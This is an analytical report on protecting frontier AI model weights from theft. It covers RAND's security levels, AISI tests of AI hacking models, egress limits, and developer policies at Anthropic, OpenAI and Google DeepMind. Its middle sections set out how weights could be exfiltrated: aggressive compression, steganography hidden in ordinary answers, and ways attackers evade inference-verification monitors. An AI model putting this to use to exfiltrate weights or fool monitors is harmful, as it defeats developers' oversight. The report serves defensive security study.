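Experts also debated heatedly whether limits on how much data can leave the system work, and how much they would hamper legitimate use. They overwhelmingly supported modern, well-run basic security infrastructure and, as the next strategic step, confidential computing, which was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Many stressed these two points independently. The experts agreed more on which measures to list than on which contribute most to security, so a company with a limited budget gets little guidance on what to do first within the higher levels.

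### Whether companies would adopt the strictest measures

Some sceptics think the top level is irrelevant because no company would implement it. In their experience, an organisation asks for the highest assurance, hears what that would take and refuses. It then builds something much weaker and calls it equivalent. Companies seem likely to drop complete isolation and the restrictions on suppliers first, because their researchers need to try things out quickly and AI developers buy chips, software and cloud services from many other firms.

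The experts' answers partly support this objection. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about the measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Competition makes that harm harder to accept, since a developer that slows down its own researchers may lose customers to one that doesn't, while the harm from a theft would fall mostly on other people.

But governments can change the incentives behind this objection by requiring strict security, paying for part of it or refusing to buy from companies that lack it. A company could also apply the strictest measures only to its most dangerous models. RAND sets out what each level would probably take and leaves others to decide which level a model needs.

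The worry about weak substitutes is harder to answer. RAND says that its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that a company may reach the same goals by other means. That flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a company claim a security level based on its own interpretation. Without an outside inspection, a customer or a government cannot tell whether the company's alternative measures are sound.

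### The scores after two years of progress in AI hacking

RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. Since then, AI models have learned to do much of the work that used to require skilled hackers. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had completed a much harder simulated attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

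Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate zones for office systems, network management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a special workstation for administrators. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to obtain the data that would give them control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

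Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

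Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The network was small, lacked the latest security updates and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. However, Zorz notes that AISI expects better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide to improve the results.

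Zero Energy does not match any of RAND's levels. Its encrypted traffic and managed logins resemble SL1 and SL2 measures, but RAND expects even an SL1 company to have a basic ability to respond to incidents. The test is therefore poor evidence about a developer whose security team is on duty day and night, and it does not show that SL3 would fail. It is much better evidence about attackers. Original hacking that takes less than a day and costs $168 is within an amateur's means, if the amateur can get such a model without its safeguards.

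That proviso currently offers some protection. In OpenAI's own tests with attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can keep trying, and they have alternatives. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that they combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with access from illegal resellers. Refusals also stop mattering once someone publishes or steals the weights of an equally capable model.

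Two years on, RAND's scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low for many of the digital vectors. Under RAND's rule, raising them would move some countermeasures to lower security levels. Suppose finding a zero-day scored 1 for amateurs (OC1) and opportunists (OC2) in 2024 and 2 for OC3, so the countermeasures first appeared at SL3. If amateurs now score 2 as well, those countermeasures belong at SL1. A company that still follows the 2024 list would meet SL1 on paper but could not stop the attackers SL1 is meant to stop.

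The gap between criminals and states may be narrowing too. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 partly because states have so many zero-days. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges that use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular is a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

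States already scored well above amateurs, so AI may change the number of their operations more than their methods. If one specialist can supervise work that used to need a team, a state could give far more targets the attention it once reserved for a few top priorities. RAND distinguishes OC4 from OC5 partly by how rare top-priority operations are, so the distinction would weaken if expertise became less scarce.

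Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. The head of the NCSC says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Later that month the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. So far, real attackers seem to be using AI mainly to carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply, which makes the basic measures at SL1 and SL2 more urgent.

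*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks attackers will benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This is plausible, since a criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, while a company has to stop work if its own agent crashes them.

AI hacking ability matters less for the 12 vectors that involve physical access or human intelligence. A model can write a persuasive message to an employee, but it doesn't make a break-in or a planted job candidate much easier. These routes were already serious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up that keeps the five grades of attacker, reports that experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every grade from OC1 to OC5. That study is about the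 ideas behind AI systems, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. An employee can't pass on a trillion weights that way, so an attacker who bribes one still needs a way to get the file copied.

An AI hacker faces the same difficulty. The models in AISI's test only had to recover a short string of characters. Someone stealing the weights of a leading model would have to get a terabyte or more out of the network before anyone noticed, and AISI did not test that.

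## Experiments on moving weights out of a data centre

A developer can slow the theft of a large weights file by capping how much data can leave the data centre. Researchers have studied two ways around such a cap: shrinking the weights before sending them, and hiding them in the model's ordinary answers.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that capping outgoing data (an egress limit) might protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model. The cap has to be enforced somewhere the attacker does not control. RAND suggests using hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity.

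The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the leak rate. If 10 gigabytes leak out each day, a 2-terabyte file takes 200 days. If the attacker first shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes 12.5 days, and if they shrink it to a hundredth, it takes two days.

Whether 200 days is enough depends on whether the security team can stop the theft in that time and how quickly the model loses its value. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a very fast theft ends before anyone can respond, while one that lasts days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. That is true for a commercial rival, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear.

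RAND's suggested caps are far stricter than 10 gigabytes a day. One option at SL3 lets authorised researchers run any code they like on the weights, as long as the total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a hardware cap of perhaps 5% a year covers every connection, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief could round the weights or take only part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the 20 years to two. Anthropic already uses egress limits, and the draft SL5 standard of 2026 includes bandwidth caps.

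### How small a stolen model can become

Developers who compress a model usually want to run it in compressed form, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can compress the weights much more, because they can unpack them after the theft and repair the damage with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

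| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed file.

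Brown and colleagues say that attackers could achieve 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". Their evidence supports roughly the lower figure, and only for the smaller model. At 14 times compression, that model lost less than two points on the exam, although its ability to predict ordinary web text declined more noticeably. The larger model lost 22 points at 11 times compression. This may be because its repair used only 50 million tokens. If so, a thief with more computing power could do better.

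The figure of 100 is based on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Its weights changed very little even when compressed to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. The researchers lacked the resources to run full evaluations on it, so the study does not show whether the compressed model would still have answered questions well. Judged by how much their weights changed, larger models seemed easier to compress than smaller ones, which is a reason for defenders not to rule out the figure.

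These reductions start from 16 bits per weight, but some developers already store their models in far fewer. Kimi K3 uses 4 bits, so reducing it to 1.15 bits per weight would make the file only about four times smaller, at roughly 400 gigabytes.

### From compression to the chance of success

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model the size that they assume for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights and a file of 3.6 terabytes. In their scenario, the attacker already controls the server and hides the data in answers to fake user accounts. The time in days is

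T = M / (k × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the file, k the compression factor, E the daily output per user, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

The next table applies the study's most favourable assumptions for the attacker, which are 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output and 32-fold compression.

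| What an average user receives each day | Time for the full file | Time for the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the attacker uses only text and faces a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft more than compression does. The study therefore suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, with only a low-bandwidth connection between them.

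The estimates are rough. They assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much the attacker sends, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, but a security team would be more likely to notice 200,000 fake accounts than 200. Someone might also notice the computing power used to compress the weights on the developer's own servers.

### Changing the weights to deter theft

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The first makes a model harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarity between the rows of each table of weights. The penalty is the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different rows, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of rows i and j. This made the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy. If the compressed file grew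 by 10%, a theft that would have taken 12.5 days would take just under 14.

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris proposed another defence, which makes the weights harder to piece together. Some parts of a model use only the product of two tables of weights, so the developer can keep changing both tables without changing the model's answers. By analogy, 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both equal 24, but a thief who copies the 6 before a change and the 2 after it gets a product of 12. The changes take little computation, but the developer has to keep loading new weights onto every server.

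A thief can, however, use the product that stays constant to line up the pieces. The researchers recovered a single layer with only tens of training steps, but relearning all the layers at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights made realignment nearly 50% less accurate and reduced the MMLU score by 6%, but they thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. They concluded that this defence is not enough by itself. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a related approach that keeps rearranging where the weights sit in a chip's memory, and reports that this makes reconstruction much harder without slowing the model down.

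The researchers preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark, or hidden mark that identifies a stolen copy. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer to encode a 128-bit message about when and where that copy was in use. An error-correcting code keeps the message readable if some of the bits change. Adding the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, and the full message survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens.

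That test was much gentler than what a thief might do. The study's own repair of a compressed model used up to a billion tokens, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark also cannot stop a theft, and the developer can read it only if the stolen file turns up, so it would do little against a state that keeps the file secret. It would suit a case like LLaMA's, where a different mark in each approved applicant's copy might have shown whose copy reached 4chan.

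### Checking answers for hidden data

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. An attacker who controls the server can choose among them to encode data in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. An egress limit slows this but cannot stop it, because the developer has to let answers through.

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The attacker on the server receives n random bits, which stand in for the weights, and encodes them in a response. A checker then either flags the response or lets it through. If the response gets through, an accomplice outside tries to reconstruct all the bits. The checker counts as secure if it flags at most a small fraction α of honest responses and the accomplice's chance of success is at most a small amount ε above that of blind guessing (2⁻ⁿ).

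The checker relies on how a model picks its words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software uses random numbers to choose one. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the choice. The developer logs each request and answer with its seed and the version of the model. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample and compares the tokens. Because it already has the complete answer, it can check every position in a single pass, which uses the hardware about three to five times more efficiently than writing the answer did.

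The sample can be small. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A 99% chance of including at least 100 of them requires a sample of 12,460.

The comparison is harder because computers don't always give exactly the same result. They round numbers as they go, so the order of a calculation matters. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips change the order of their sums depending on how busy they are. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

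To measure how often answers vary when the request and seed stay the same, the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one request 1,000 times. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points in the tree they formed. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2%.

The researchers calculated how much data an attacker can hide in this variation. At each position, a choice among m tokens that the checker would accept carries log₂ m bits, so one acceptable token carries no data and two allow one bit. With no checker, the attacker can choose any token in the vocabulary, which carries about 16 bits.

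The experiments used four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights and 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the possible information could get through, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take at least 200 days. The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and the main text as 0.01%.

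Real weights can be compressed, unlike the random bits used in the game. If a thief can shrink the file by a factor of 14, the 200 days become about two weeks. The result also depends on secure logs, an uncompromised checker, and seeds and samples that the attacker cannot predict or influence. Rinberg and colleagues consider the extra cost small, but a developer would still need separate servers, secure storage for every conversation and staff to investigate alarms. The checker would also need changes to work with speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft the text.

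### What later tests found

Two papers from 2026 found weaknesses in this method. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* reports that an attacker who chooses the prompts can double the leak, which reduces the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, examined what happens when the checker runs continuously. On four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the recomputed ones, so 41 to 87% of complete honest answers contained at least one mismatch. They set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. Within 250 answers, it had raised a false alarm on nearly every honest stream of traffic, and a security team that gets false alarms this often will soon ignore them.

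Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed were much harder to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor had caught none of them after 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token.

That leak is very slow. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, leaking a 1-terabyte file would take almost three years, or a little over two months after 16-fold compression. But an attacker who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key, which may be 256 bits long and would fit into about 8,500 tokens at the same leak rate.

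The compression study and the verification study both assume that the attacker has already broken in, so they do not measure how hard it is to reach the weights. Neither involved a real intrusion or a leading closed model. Neither offers protection against someone who carries the weights out on a hard drive, because the data would not cross the network.

### The dispute over output limits

Some of RAND's experts called egress limits incredibly useful and thought a developer could introduce them without significantly restricting legitimate use. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm normal service. RAND does not give the experts' reasons, but later work offers arguments for both sides.

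The sceptics can point out that a cap has to leave room for everything customers receive. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay theft of the weights by roughly one day. RAND's suggested cap for SL4 would let a 2-terabyte model send out only 100 gigabytes a year, and OpenAI's customers would use up a day's share of that in 24 seconds.

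A developer could apply the cap to each machine instead. The two servers that ran Kimi K3 in July 2026 would produce only about 19 gigabytes of text a year at the speed their user reported, or 1.2% of the size of the weights. But a large developer has many machines with the same weights, and an attacker who controls 10,000 of them could take a different part from each. If each machine sent out 5% of the weights a year, the attacker would have the whole file in less than 18 hours.

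Supporters of caps can answer that no attacker could use the whole connection unnoticed. One reader of Rinberg's post remarked that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Under a cap, an attacker must steal the weights either slowly or conspicuously, and Rinberg sees the cap as a way to gain time for monitoring and response.

Developers can also set a tighter cap if they compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compress chatbot conversations to 18% of their size without losing a word, and to 9% with versions of the model fine-tuned for each topic. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly reduced solutions to competition maths problems to under 4% of their size. Most customers would probably accept lossless compression, since they would receive exactly the same text, but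 rewriting changes what they read.

In the most extreme version, a strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply. This fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that the weaker model had got wrong but the stronger one could solve, depending on the test. On the easier tests, most of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work, so the method is far from a full substitute for the stronger model's answers.

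Compressing the output text tenfold lets a developer lower the cap on outgoing data tenfold, but a thief more than cancels that gain by compressing the weights 14-fold. A cap alone is therefore weak protection for a busy public service, as sceptics argue. Supporters have a better case where few people need the output. A researcher limited to 1 gigabyte a month, a quota RAND suggests, would need 83 years to take out a terabyte of weights, or about five years if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

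## Anthropic's ASL-3 security and what other developers promise

RAND left others to decide which models need which level of protection. Several AI companies do this in voluntary policies. They test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to guard a model's weights more closely once it reaches a certain threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

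### Why Claude Opus 4 triggered ASL-3

A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then applies a deployment standard, which guards against misuse of the hosted model mainly through filters that block dangerous answers, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the weights.

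Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, but it kept the option of returning to the lower level, ASL-2. Acting before there is proof makes sense for weights in particular, since they could be stolen while tests are still under way. By February 2026, Anthropic described its most powerful models as having the ability in question.

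### The main controls

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. It considers most of them established good practice and calls only one, its egress limits, more experimental. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary and hoped to eventually set them low enough to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. The work was also useful because engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

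Anthropic also requires a second person's approval for access to the weights. The employee requesting access must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the approval expires automatically. A thief who steals one password or bribes one employee still needs someone else's approval. The rule is weaker if colleagues approve requests out of habit.

Other controls protect the surrounding systems. Employees' computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a digital signature. Anthropic's earlier plans for ASL-3 also included decoys such as fake model weights. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the low end of the 5 to 10% that the standard anticipated.

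In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, some of which it had not described in detail before. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Technical restrictions keep employees from saving weights to storage outside the protected area. The systems also reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even if the login is valid. These are sensible defenses against the stolen-password attacks on RAND's list.

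It is hard to tell from a list of controls how consistently a company applies them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It also serves Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of the weights also depends on those companies' systems. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders.

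### The attackers ASL-3 covers and excludes

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers attacks by political activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use untargeted methods against many organisations.

The ASL-3 standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the employees who are best placed to steal the weights, although the two-person rule still makes theft harder for them.

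Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, which means wording requests to get past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The first point is plausible, but the second is incomplete because one employee is enough to put the weights on the internet, where everyone else can download them, as happened with LLaMA.

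Anthropic has given two reasons for excluding state attackers. In its 2025 policy, it assumed that a model at this threshold would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm, which is reasonable for weapons that states already know how to build. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second reason is more worrying because it also applies to models that a state would find very useful, such as for hacking.

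AI is also making it harder to justify excluding some non-state groups from the attackers ASL-3 covers. Anthropic counted about ten of these excluded groups in 2025, when few organisations could build new attacks from zero-days. If models like GPT-6.2 Astra give many more organisations that ability, ASL-3 will have to either cover stronger attackers than it did at first or exclude a growing share of attackers.

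By RAND's definitions, ASL-3 falls between SL2 and SL3. Like SL3, it is meant to stop crime syndicates, but it does not cover all the insiders SL3 should stop.

### How the policy changed

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times. Version 3.4, from July, is still in force, according to Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026. The table shows the changes that matter most for weight security.

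| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with detailed measures for ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces many of the detailed measures with an overall goal, says which attackers ASL-3 covers, and drops protection against distillation from ASL-2 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Clarifies which abilities would require more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 |
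| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revise thresholds, reporting and outside review |

The largest change came with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises only what the company expects to achieve regardless of its competitors. It recommends stricter measures for all developers, but says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

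Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, which is about as strict as its earlier promise. For more dangerous models, its policy has become looser and less specific. If a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but for its own models it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. It has stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid.

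Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument about training and releasing models, but it is less convincing about protecting weights from theft. If a careful developer's weights are stolen, its rivals get the model anyway, so better security helps that developer whether or not competitors improve theirs.

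Outsiders disagreed about whether the rewrite was an improvement. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep in practice, but worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees almost no meaningful commitments about releases in the new version. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides what counts as one.

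### The research threshold of November 2026

The difference between plans and recommendations soon mattered. One RSP threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, met the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain.

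At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights even against teams backed by leading states, which it says would probably require security of about SL4. That may not be enough, because SL4 is meant only for routine state operations, and a state might well make stealing such a model a top priority.

For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage, but it does not promise SL4. The 2025 versions of the policy were stricter, requiring at least an ASL-4 security standard, meant to protect against state-level attackers, before Anthropic could continue with a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so the same announcement might not have triggered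 the old rule.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of the research projects, which tested how the company's main work would function under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to work on more immediate improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure lost productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to physical security.

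In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights. This resembles the method that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for finding hidden data, but Anthropic's stated aim is to detect tampering with the model. The company now digitally signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless error.

Anthropic's main security goal is to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. The public version of the roadmap leaves out details that could help attackers, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the main goal is.

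Anthropic still holds models back voluntarily. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company delayed a new model at the end of November and restricted employees' use of it. Its stated reasons were weak misuse filters and the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions such as hacking, and did not include theft of the weights.

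### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Trigger | Required security | RAND levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons, with higher thresholds for new weapons and automated research | ASL-3 or better, with stricter security only as a recommendation | About SL4 at the higher thresholds, as a recommendation |
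| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard, and a "Critical" standard it had yet to write | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research | A recommended level for each capability | SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for faster AI research, SL4 for fully automated AI research |

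Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's because it assigns a security level to each danger. The levels are fairly low. For a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, the framework recommends RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 requires stronger security for such a model. OpenAI's High standard calls for layered defences, restricted access, monitoring and independent audits, but OpenAI does not tie these measures to a grade of attacker, so it is unclear whether the standard is meant to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

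OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, a level for which its 2025 framework had not yet defined a security standard. Under that framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had defined the standard. Since OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra, it has presumably written a Critical standard or changed the rule. The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

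The rating makes strong security more urgent, regardless of what the framework requires. AISI's tests with the safeguards switched off show roughly what capabilities a thief would get, and the thief could use them to attack other targets, perhaps including other AI developers.

### Outside estimates and what outsiders can check

Outside estimates of the developers' actual security are few and mostly old. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that leading laboratories could barely keep out amateurs, let alone North Korea. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues in April 2025. It puts a leading American company at about SL2 in early 2026. Both estimates are informed guesses that predate ASL-3.

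The companies' own statements are a better guide, though they indicate only the upper limit of how secure the companies are. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not yet stop determined states or insiders with access to the weights, which rules out SL4 and probably SL3 as RAND defines them. Its security may have improved since. It may also be worse than the company believes, because the company can't report gaps that nobody has noticed.

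Such gaps can last for months. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The filters were a central part of ASL-3, though they don't protect the weights. The public learned of the problem only because Anthropic reported it.

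Anthropic says it withholds details to protect trade secrets and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Its February report, for example, omits part of the description of the two-person rule. The concern about attackers is fair, since a list of exceptions and unfinished work would help a thief choose where to start. But withholding details also prevents customers from telling whether the security is strong or weak.

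Independent inspectors could examine the details without publishing them. Anthropic has security certificates, hires outside testers to attack its systems and has had auditors review its ASL-3 design. The certificates cover good general practice, and if testers fail to break in, that is weak evidence that a state with more time and money would fail too. The RSP also provides for a yearly outside review, but the review only covers whether the company followed its procedures. GovAI concluded that the new risk reports and roadmaps "still largely rely on self-reporting".

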